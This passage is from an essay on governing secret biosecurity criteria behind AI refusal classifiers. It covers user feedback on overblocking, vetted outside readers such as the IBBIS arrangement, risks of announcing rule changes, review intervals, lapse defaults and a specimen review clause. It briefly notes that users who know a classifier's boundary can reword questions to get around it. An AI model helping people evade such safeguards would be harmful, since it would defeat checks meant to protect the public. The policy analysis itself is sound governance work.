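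Reviewers need users to tell them what a restriction costs. For example, the public comments on *Brucella* described costs to farms that a committee reading scientific journals could easily have missed.

People affected by a secret rule can describe the harm without knowing which rule caused it. A vet can report that she asked about growing the Marlow virus, got an answer from a weaker model, and lost two weeks as a result. If the developer has a record of the request, its staff can look for the entry responsible. Requests for exemptions are useful in the same way. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* form lets scientists ask to work with "restricted keywords or sequences" on its platform of biological models, with a wait of up to 30 days. If many applicants asked for the same keyword and reviewers approved nearly all of them, the restriction would probably be too broad.

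But the vet can't rebut a reason she has never heard. If the entry wrongly assumes that no vaccine exists, she could correct it in one sentence, but she can't know that vaccines matter. The developer could attach a short reason to each refusal, such as "no widely available vaccine". This would reveal part of the rule, though usually a part that an informed reader would have guessed.

Complaints also come from an unrepresentative group, since many people give up without complaining and others never ask. A developer can correct for some of this by contacting a sample of the users it blocked, but it has to choose the sample carefully. Suppose the system blocks a million requests a year, of which 200 concern the Marlow virus. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.2 Marlow requests on average, so it would probably miss the problem. If staff instead took 20 requests under each of 400 entries,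 they would have 8,000 to read, including 20 about the Marlow virus. They would first need a way to match requests to entries, which may be difficult because a classifier learns from examples rather than looking up one rule at a time.

Users can therefore supply much of the evidence without knowing the rules, but they can't check whether the developer has understood it or weighed it against a real danger. Someone outside the company has to read the rules to check that.

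### Outsiders who can read the secret

Developers can keep their criteria from the public and still show them to a few outsiders. In the Paraphrase Project, for example, the researchers considered their work too dangerous to publish in full but still had to let other scientists check it.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They alerted suppliers and US officials privately, and the software's makers updated it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners, after which the team delayed publication until the updates were widely used. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the resulting paper in *Science* (October 2025), reports that the updates greatly improved detection.

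Peer review then ran into the sceptic's problem that reviewers can't vouch for evidence they haven't seen. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The journal eventually accepted an arrangement in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive material.

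A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews the request. The data and code are divided into several tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity. Microsoft also lists provisions "for declassification when risks subside", and for trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

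On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS names three kinds of restricted material: the redesigned protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the project's code. IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons, and they can reply if they think the reasons are wrong.

Some of the original secrecy has already ended. In 2023 the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council read an early paper on the finding and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it. That paper is now in the appendix to the *Science* article, which also restores a good deal of detail left out of the December 2024 preprint. Wittmann recalls that the makers of the major screening tools fixed the original gap within a week or two, but that the research team then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish.

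The provision for declassification is much less definite than the rest. Microsoft's description makes it depend on the risks subsiding, but doesn't define what would count as that or give a date, a review interval or a named person to decide. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later tested harmless stand-in proteins and judged current design tools not yet powerful enough to pose the threat reliably. Without a defined trigger, someone could cite that result as a reason to release the data now or as a reason to wait and see what better tools can do with it.

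James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, who co-authored the study, would like to see it repeated every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old. If the IBBIS committee had to reconsider the restrictions after each repeat, it would have a set time for the review and new evidence to consider. The endowment currently protects the programme from running out of money, but it also means that nobody has to ask for more funding and explain why the secrecy should continue.

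Outside readers need to be independent as well as expert. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists Alexanian among the contributors, alongside staff of companies that make DNA or screening software. An organisation with a co-author on the paper therefore controls who may check it. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans also co-wrote the later laboratory study. Few people know the subject well, so this overlap doesn't suggest bad faith, but an AI developer would have to choose readers from the same small group. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter for pathogen data who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders. For hazard criteria, someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the readers, and should include people burdened by the criteria, such as a livestock vet, as well as biosecurity specialists.

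Experts may also be unable to see how their advice is recorded. The Scientist's *CIA openness report to be classified?* describes a meeting on bioterrorism at which the CIA heard from leading microbiologists, many of whom had little or no contact with the security services. The meeting was unclassified so that people without top security clearance could attend. Afterwards the scientists learned that the agency was preparing a short classified summary. Those without clearance would have no way to check whether it recorded their advice correctly. A developer should let each adviser read at least the part of the record that contains their own advice.

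### Criteria that anyone can read

Two recent proposals publish their criteria and restrict something else. The Biosecurity Data Levels from Bloomfield and colleagues restrict new pathogen data, with checks that rise from managed access at the lowest restricted level to pre-screening of users at the highest. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the nonprofit NTI, restrict the tools. They sort AI models for biology into four levels according to how much the models could help someone cause harm, and set out who should get access to each:

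| Risk level | Who may have the complete model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello also publish the kinds of misuse that should put a model in a higher level. They can do so because their restrictions depend mainly on who the user is, and knowing that experts fear a certain kind of model doesn't help anyone pass an identity check. A public AI system mostly checks what the user asks, so someone who knows the boundary can reword the question to get around it. This difference limits what developers can copy from the two proposals, but developers could still publish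 their rules for trusted access in full while withholding the classifier's rules.

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data levels, complains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are risky, so some developers make their own best guess and leave viral data out of training. If they also keep their guesses secret, they can't correct one another's mistakes.

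A developer could publish general principles and keep the details in a confidential annex. This helps only if the public part is precise enough to dispute. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a test they consider too vague. Their own definitions of the data levels use the same phrase, and they would leave the exact rules to a new Pathogen Data Board.

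A better principle for hazard criteria might be "We restrict detailed questions about growing viruses that can infect people if no vaccine is widely stocked." The vet could see from this that a new vaccine might change whether the restriction applies, and the sensitive laboratory details could stay in the annex. She could not challenge "we restrict dangerous virology", because no fact would count against it.

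Both proposals have fairly loose provisions for review. Bloomfield and colleagues want their Board to revisit the details "regularly". *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a later article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, asks governments to "regularly reassess" the restrictions. Carter and Butchello want updates as technology advances, experts resolve uncertainties about risk and good practice develops. None of the three specifies a review interval in years, although US agencies comply better with review requirements when the law sets one.

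Bloomfield and colleagues are stricter about individual decisions. They would guarantee researchers a time limit for decisions on classifying data or granting access, and an appeal to an independent body. They cite as a warning the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary or obscure, and appealing is difficult or impossible. So even when a rule is published, researchers may not learn why a committee refused them.

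Periodic review also needs staff to carry it out. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia doubts that NTI's framework will catch on in university laboratories, because promotion committees reward open release and a restricted tool costs money to host for years. Carter and Butchello accept that developers with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even simple checks on users. Such developers would probably not have time to reconsider their risk levels as well. A large AI company has the money for reviews but could still leave them to whoever happens to be free.

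### Reasons written down now and published later

Reviewers could record why they kept each entry and publish the reasons some years later. This wouldn't help the vet in the meantime, but it could make reviewers more careful if they expected someone to compare their reasons with what happened.

The record is useful only if it contains a claim that later readers can test. They can't test "still sensitive", but if the reviewers wrote "no vaccine exists, and we expect none before 2030", anyone who opened the file after the vaccine's approval in March 2028 would see that the reason no longer applied. The file should also contain any dissenting opinions, and the evidence that reviewers asked for but didn't receive. Independent readers could see all this without waiting for publication.

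Publishing the reasons for a rule can be more dangerous than publishing the rule, because an explanation of why a laboratory step is difficult may teach an attacker more than the name of the step. Before releasing old reasons, staff would have to check them as carefully as the entries.

The sceptic is right to doubt a review in which the people who wrote a rule reread their own work and nobody else sees it. The sceptic's argument is much weaker against a review that examines a sample of blocked users, includes independent readers and leaves a record that others can check. Such a review costs more, and each additional reader could leak the rules.

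### What a list of changes gives away

Regulators normally publish what they changed at the end of a review. An AI developer that did this would reveal what its experts had just recognised as dangerous. Until other developers made the same change, it would also reveal questions that their systems might still answer.

Even a vague announcement can help an attacker. Suppose the attacker thinks the new entry is equally likely to be any of 50 recently published techniques. If the developer announces an addition "in virology", and only five of the 50 concern viruses, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from 2 per cent to 20 per cent.

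The Paraphrase team handled a similar problem by borrowing a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until others can install a fix. Around July 2024 they told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, about the gap and the updated software. The *Science* article followed more than a year later. An AI developer could likewise add the entry at once, warn its rivals privately and tell the public afterwards. The delay wouldn't protect models that people had already downloaded.

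Removals are safer to announce than additions, and researchers need to know about them. But a list of removals can still expose what remains. If a developer announced that nine of ten related viruses were no longer restricted, readers would infer that the tenth still was. A developer that usually announces its changes can also reveal something by not announcing one.

A developer could avoid most of this by publishing in the same form on fixed dates. It might give the number of entries added, narrowed and removed, and the rates of overblocking and missed hazards before and after the changes. The error rates matter more than the counts. Independent readers would also get the full list.

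Outsiders who rerun refusal benchmarks will detect some changes to the criteria even if the developer doesn't announce them. Hiding a change that others can easily measure does little for safety and makes the developer look evasive.

### Why publication needs a stricter test

A developer that regrets lifting a restriction can restore it. Some users will already have answers and may pass them on, but the system stops giving out more. The developer can do very little, however, once it has published a criterion. Axios makes the same point about hazardous biological data, which nobody can recall from the open web. Carter and Butchello think some version of a complete model will probably always be available once a developer has openly shared it.

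Governments have tried to withdraw information that was already public. The Federation of American Scientists' *NARA Releases Second Memo on Document Reclassification* describes two agreements under which the US National Archives would withdraw records from its public collections, one with the CIA in October 2001 and one with the Air Force in March 2002. The researcher Matthew Aid eventually discovered the withdrawals, and the Archives released the agreements. Withdrawing a record does not remove copies that readers have already made, and news of the withdrawal gives people a reason to look for them.

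A simple calculation shows how much this difference can matter. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is a mistake, *h* the harm a mistake does each month, and *m* the number of months the harm lasts. The expected harm is then

*p* × *h* × *m*.

Suppose a developer would notice a wrongly lifted restriction and restore it after three months, while a wrongly published criterion would help attackers for 60 months. If *p* and *h* are the same in both cases, the expected harm from publication is 20 times as large. If the benefits are also the same, a committee that accepts a 10 per cent chance of error when it lifts a restriction should accept only a 0.5 per cent chance when it publishes a criterion.

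In practice *h* is often smaller for publication, because reading a rule usually helps an attacker less than getting the answer it blocks. For a very general rule, *h* may be close to zero. Also, outsiders can't correct a rule for as long as it stays secret. The calculation therefore supports demanding more certainty before publishing a detailed criterion, but not keeping everything secret.

A good first question for such a test, which Alexanian describes, is whether making an item public would change the risk at all, given what people can already find. Reviewers should then ask whether it would change the risk once more capable AI models exist, because those models may make better use of the same text. They will often get this wrong. Pannu told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do.

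That is a reason to publish in steps. A developer could show a criterion to independent readers, then publish a general version, and release the detail only if neither step had caused trouble. The Paraphrase paper similarly restored details that its preprint had left out, and the process could have stopped at any point.

Outbreaks leave less time for this. If officials lifted the restrictions on a pathogen's data during an outbreak, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, nobody could retrieve the data afterwards. The same proposal includes secure computer systems for the most sensitive data, which may partly solve this problem because approved researchers can run their analyses there without taking copies away. An AI developer has an easier choice. If the Marlow virus began to spread among people, the developer could answer everyone's questions about it while keeping the text of the old rule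 secret, then restore the restriction afterwards if there was still a reason to.

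## How often to review and what happens when a deadline is missed

A review corrects nothing until its result reaches the classifier, and staff may miss the review date. A timing rule therefore has to set how often reviews happen, limit the delay in applying their results, and specify what happens to an entry if nobody acts by the deadline.

### The average delay

Suppose a developer starts a review every *T* months and each review takes *L* months to have an effect. If regulators license a vaccine the day after a review starts, the outdated entry waits almost the whole of *T* for the next one. If they license it the day before, the entry hardly waits at all. When such changes arrive evenly, the average wait is half the interval, so the average delay before the developer corrects the rule is

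*T*/2 + *L*.

For the select agent list, *T* is two years and the last round took 58 months, or about 4.8 years, so the average delay is about 5.8 years. Starting a review every year would cut the delay by only six months, and even continuous review would leave a delay of about 4.8 years.

| Interval between reviews | Processing lag | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 58 months | 70 months |
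| 12 months | 58 months | 64 months |
| Continuous | 58 months | 58 months |
| 24 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months |

The last three rows use a lag of two months, slightly more than Anthropic needed to revise the Fable 5 rules. Moving from two-yearly to yearly reviews cuts the delay by six months with either lag, which is a 9 per cent reduction with the long lag and 43 per cent with the short one. A developer should measure its lag, including the time a finished change waits for approval, before it debates the review interval.

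The formula assumes that staff can start one review before finishing the previous one. APHIS counts its two years from the completion of the previous review, so its reviews run in sequence. If each review took 58 months and the next began 24 months after it ended, the starting dates would be 82 months apart. The average delay would be half that interval (41 months) plus the 58-month review, or more than eight years.

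AI companies launch models much faster than that. Fable 5.1 came out about three months after Fable 5, and OpenAI's second GPT-Rosalind model about two months after the first. At one launch every three months, a company would launch eight models in a two-year interval and about 23 in a 70-month delay. Some new models have much the same biological capabilities as their predecessors, but staff have to check each one to find that out.

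More frequent reviews also take more staff time. In a simple model, let each review cost *c*, let *r* changes arrive each month, and let each uncorrected change cost *s* a month. The total monthly cost is

*c*/*T* + *rs*(*T*/2 + *L*),

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rs*). With invented figures of 18 staff-days for a review, one change every two months and a cost equal to two staff-days a month for each change, the best interval is six months. If changes came a quarter as often, it would be twelve. The lag doesn't affect the best interval, so a slow approval process is no excuse for reviewing less often.

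### Whether the old rule should persist or lapse

Some reviews will be late whatever the interval. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that staff finish on time if the old entry persists after a missed deadline, and *q*<sub>1</sub> the chance if it lapses. Normally *q*<sub>1</sub> should be higher, because anyone who wants to keep the entry has to act. Let *s* be the monthly cost of a stale entry and *h* the monthly harm of having none. If late reviews take equally long under both defaults, lapse is better only if

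(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*h* < (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)*s*.

With illustrative values of 0.2 for *q*<sub>0</sub> and 0.9 for *q*<sub>1</sub>, this becomes 0.1*h* < 0.8*s*, so *h* must be less than eight times *s*.

British records give some idea of *q*<sub>0</sub>. UK departments must review many regulations some years after introducing them. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) explains that the results help ministers decide whether to retain, amend, repeal or replace a measure. The committee, which scrutinises departments' evidence on regulation, found in 2021 that departments had completed only 40 per cent of these reviews on time, according to its *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025). The environment department, Defra, had completed none of its reviews of environmental laws on time. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator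 criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reports that 49 of the 56 required reviews were late or missing, and the other seven were not yet due.

A value for *q*<sub>1</sub> is harder to find. Most of the Israeli temporary laws in a study described by Oxford Law Blogs (2017) expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures renew nearly everything. But a legislature may let a law expire because it no longer wants it, so the share that expired doesn't show how often legislators missed a deadline by mistake. Congress has let several security laws lapse that most of its members probably wanted to keep, so 0.9 looks optimistic. If *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.4 and *q*<sub>1</sub> is only 0.7, *h* must be less than twice *s*.

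The comparison also leaves out the chance that the entry is still correct. Only an outdated entry imposes the cost *s* by persisting, and only a sound one causes the harm *h* by lapsing. If *p* is the chance that the entry is outdated at the deadline, lapse is better only if

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*)*h* < (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)*ps*.

When *p* is one half, the first pair of values again gives a limit of 8*s*. If only one entry in ten is outdated, the limit falls to about 0.9*s*, so lapse would be better only if losing a sound entry did less harm than keeping a stale one.

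For catastrophic hazards, *h* is very large even when misuse is unlikely. Suppose that removing an entry on pandemic viruses adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of an outbreak that costs a trillion dollars. The expected harm is $10 million a month. If the stale entry would cost researchers $100,000 a month, *h* is 100 times *s*. Even if the entry has a 50 per cent chance of being stale, staff would have to meet more than 99.2 per cent of their deadlines for lapse to be the better default. These figures are invented, but total lapse would still be the wrong default if *h* were much smaller.

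By contrast, letting a low-risk entry lapse can be the better choice. An entry on a common crop fungus might prevent $2,000 of expected harm a month and cost plant scientists $5,000. If it is as likely to be outdated as not, lapse is better even if the threat of lapse doesn't make anyone more punctual. Gersen similarly favors temporary legislation as the norm, but only in certain well-specified policy domains.

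Developers could easily underestimate *s* because much of the loss is research that nobody does. APHIS found that controls on *Brucella* had effectively prohibited vaccine trials that relied on natural transmission. Few couriers would carry samples, and high shipping costs discouraged laboratories from sharing them. Research on valley fever increased after regulators took its fungi off the list in 2012. A count of complaints would miss most of these losses.

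### Who pays for a missed deadline

The threat of lapse makes people meet deadlines only if they fear the consequences. In Pennsylvania, a late state budget used to mean a government shutdown. In 2009, the state's supreme court ruled that state workers must be paid even without a budget. Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *Why elections mean faster state budgets in Pennsylvania* (2026) reports that one later budget was delayed by 270 days and that negotiations in 2025 lasted 135 days. The ruling can't be the whole explanation, because late budgets had already become more common since 2003, during a period when control of the state government was usually divided between the parties.

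The 2025 delay still did harm, mostly to people who had no vote on the budget. In a survey of nearly 200 community service organisations, most had used up their emergency funds, and close to half had cut staff, hours or services. In 2026, when many legislators faced an election, they finished the budget within two weeks of the deadline, and they seem to have hurried because the consequences would fall on them. If a biological restriction lapsed, the public would likewise bear most of the danger, while the staff who missed the date might not notice any effect.

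A harsh default can also encourage brinkmanship. Louk and Gamage (2015) compare US budget talks to a game of chicken, in which the side least afraid of a shutdown has the advantage. They favour a default budget, set in advance, over a shutdown. Inside an AI company, a product team that wanted fewer refusals might be in no hurry to agree on terms for renewing a safety rule that would otherwise lapse, but if the rule stayed in force by default, its defenders would have no reason to hurry.

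Research on sunset laws gives qualified support to a credible threat of expiry. The Archbridge Institute concludes that expiry dates on rules help only when legislators examine the rules seriously and the rules lapse unless someone acts. *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, published by the Cicero Institute, which promotes the research, describes a comparison of US states from 1963 to 2022. The comparison tested whether sunset laws made government leaner and more efficient, so it can't show whether expiry keeps safety rules sound. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that expiry and review clauses had so far done little to reduce regulatory burdens, which it attributes partly to existing rules already having influential supporters.

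### Designs between persistence and lapse

*Staggered expiry* spreads the work and limits the damage from one missed date. Most Australian regulations of this kind lapse on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration (Australian Government, 2024). A developer with 400 entries and a two-year cycle could review 100 every six months. It should still review related entries together, because staff who reviewed two similar viruses a year apart could easily leave contradictory rules.

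*Fallback to a narrower core* replaces an expired rule with a smaller one. Congress did something similar in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency until March 1986 to write rules for businesses that produced small quantities of hazardous waste. If the agency missed the deadline, Congress's own requirements would apply, so the waste would still be regulated. For hazard criteria, the fallback could keep the most dangerous steps restricted and release the rest. In the pandemic example, a fallback that prevented 95 per cent of the harm would reduce *h* from 100 times *s* to 5 times *s*, below the limit of 8 times *s*.

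*Short extensions with written reasons* help when a delay is nobody's fault. Australian regulators can ask the Attorney-General to postpone a rule's expiry date by 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. The Australian Government (2024) lists conditions that include a delay the regulator could not have foreseen and avoided, and a rule that is likely to end within 24 months anyway. The Attorney-General must publish reasons with the certificate granting the extension. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, adds that a certificate can't revive a lapsed rule, so regulators have to ask in time. Two years would be far too long for a developer, but the developer could also require someone other than the rule's owner to grant the extension.

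*Escalation to an outside body* has had mixed results in Britain. In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee published a league table of late departments and obtained promises from eight of them. The committee's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the transport department missed its June 2025 target, still had nine reviews outstanding and would not give a new date. The business department also missed its target. Four of its five outstanding reviews had become overdue since the committee's previous report, so it had apparently cleared most of its old reviews but fallen behind on newer ones.

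Management inside a department can matter as much as publicity. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) credits Defra with internal guidance and regular reporting that other departments could copy. It also reports that departments had sent the committee only 30 reviews since the start of 2021, compared with 140 assessments of proposed measures. The committee doesn't see every review, but the difference is still large. Officials probably give assessments priority over reviews because a minister is waiting for the new rule.

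*Event triggers alongside scheduled reviews* shorten the wait for an update when someone foresaw the change. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, which Senator Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, includes a loose trigger of this kind. It would require updates to the screening rules every two years, and earlier whenever the Commerce Secretary thought advances in technology called for them. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, but the bill sets no consequence for a Secretary who missed the review and doesn't require the annual report to Congress to mention the lapse.

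Suppose staff review every twelve months, so a change waits six months on average for a review, and a two-month lag brings the average delay to eight months. If triggers caught 60 per cent of changes after one month, the average wait would fall to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6, or 3 months. The total delay would then be five months, the same as with six-monthly reviews and no triggers.

### A specimen clause

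The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any developer's policy. It covers restrictions only, so the secrecy of each entry's text would need its own date.

1. **Sorting.** Staff mark an entry as core if misuse of the content could kill many people, and otherwise as margin. They record the facts that justify each entry.
2. **Dates.** Staff review core entries every six months and margin entries every twelve, in staggered groups of related subjects. Each result must take effect within 60 days of the review date.
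3. **Events.** Staff start a review within 14 days if a recorded fact changes, if tests show that a model gives materially more dangerous help, or if the developer plans to launch a more capable model. The 60 days run from that start.
4. **Missed dates.** If a result is late, a core entry stays in force, while a narrower text that staff have already trained and tested replaces a margin entry. Staff notify an outside panel within seven days, and the panel decides what happens to a core entry within 30 days of the notice.
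5. **Launches.** The developer launches no more capable model until staff have finished every core review that is due, including any that the launch itself requires.
6. **Extensions.** Before a deadline passes, the panel may extend it once, by up to 30 days, with written reasons.
7. **Urgent additions.** Staff may add an entry at once. It counts as core, and its first review starts within 60 days.

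Some of these provisions have precedents, but all the time limits are invented:

| Provision | Nearest precedent | What is new here |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered dates | Australia's twice-yearly expiry dates | Grouping by biological subject |
| Events alongside dates | S. 3741 | The named events |
| Narrower fallback | The 1984 hazardous waste law and the default budgets that Louk and Gamage favour | A classifier trained in advance |
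| Outside panel | The Regulatory Policy Committee | The power to decide an overdue core entry |
| Hold on launches | Loosely, capability thresholds in developers' safety policies | The link to overdue reviews |
| Extensions | Australian deferral certificates | A single extension |
| Urgent additions | Provisional listings in S. 3741 | A fixed first review |

Suppose the team's only virologist resigns and nobody carries out the reviews due on 1 May 2028. The results should have taken effect by 30 June, so on 1 July the narrower text replaces the margin entry on the Marlow virus. Users can then ask about growing it, but not about making it spread between people or resist treatment. The core entry on pandemic viruses stays in force. The panel is told of the missed review by 7 July and has until 6 August to decide what to do with the core entry. The developer can't launch a stronger model until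 the core review is finished.

The hold on launches means that a late review also delays the company's products, but it tempts staff to approve a core entry without reading the evidence. The panel would have to check a sample of finished reviews and should also confirm that each fallback is ready to use. A company that wrote this clause for itself could waive it when a rival launched first, unless a contract or law made it binding.

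Suppose tests in August 2028 show that a model already in public use gives much better advice on failed laboratory cultures when connected to new software. A rule that required review only at launches would not apply, because no launch is planned. Under the clause, staff can block the whole subject that day by sending those requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They must start reviewing the block within 60 days and put the result into effect within another 60. The block could inconvenience researchers for about four months, but they would know when to expect a decision.

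This works only if someone is testing models between launches. Otherwise the gain could go unnoticed until the next six-monthly review, and perhaps longer if the reviewers read only the written entries.

Suppose regulators license the Marlow vaccine in March 2028, and health services stock it the same month. If staff recorded "no widely stocked vaccine" as the reason for the entry, that is no longer true, so they must start a review within 14 days and put the result into effect within 60 more. The correction takes effect by mid-June, whereas the two-yearly review in the earlier example would not have begun until January 2029. If staff overlook the news, the entry stays as it is until its yearly review. If regulators later withdraw the vaccine because it doesn't work, the recorded reason is true again, and staff can restore the restriction as an urgent addition while they review it.
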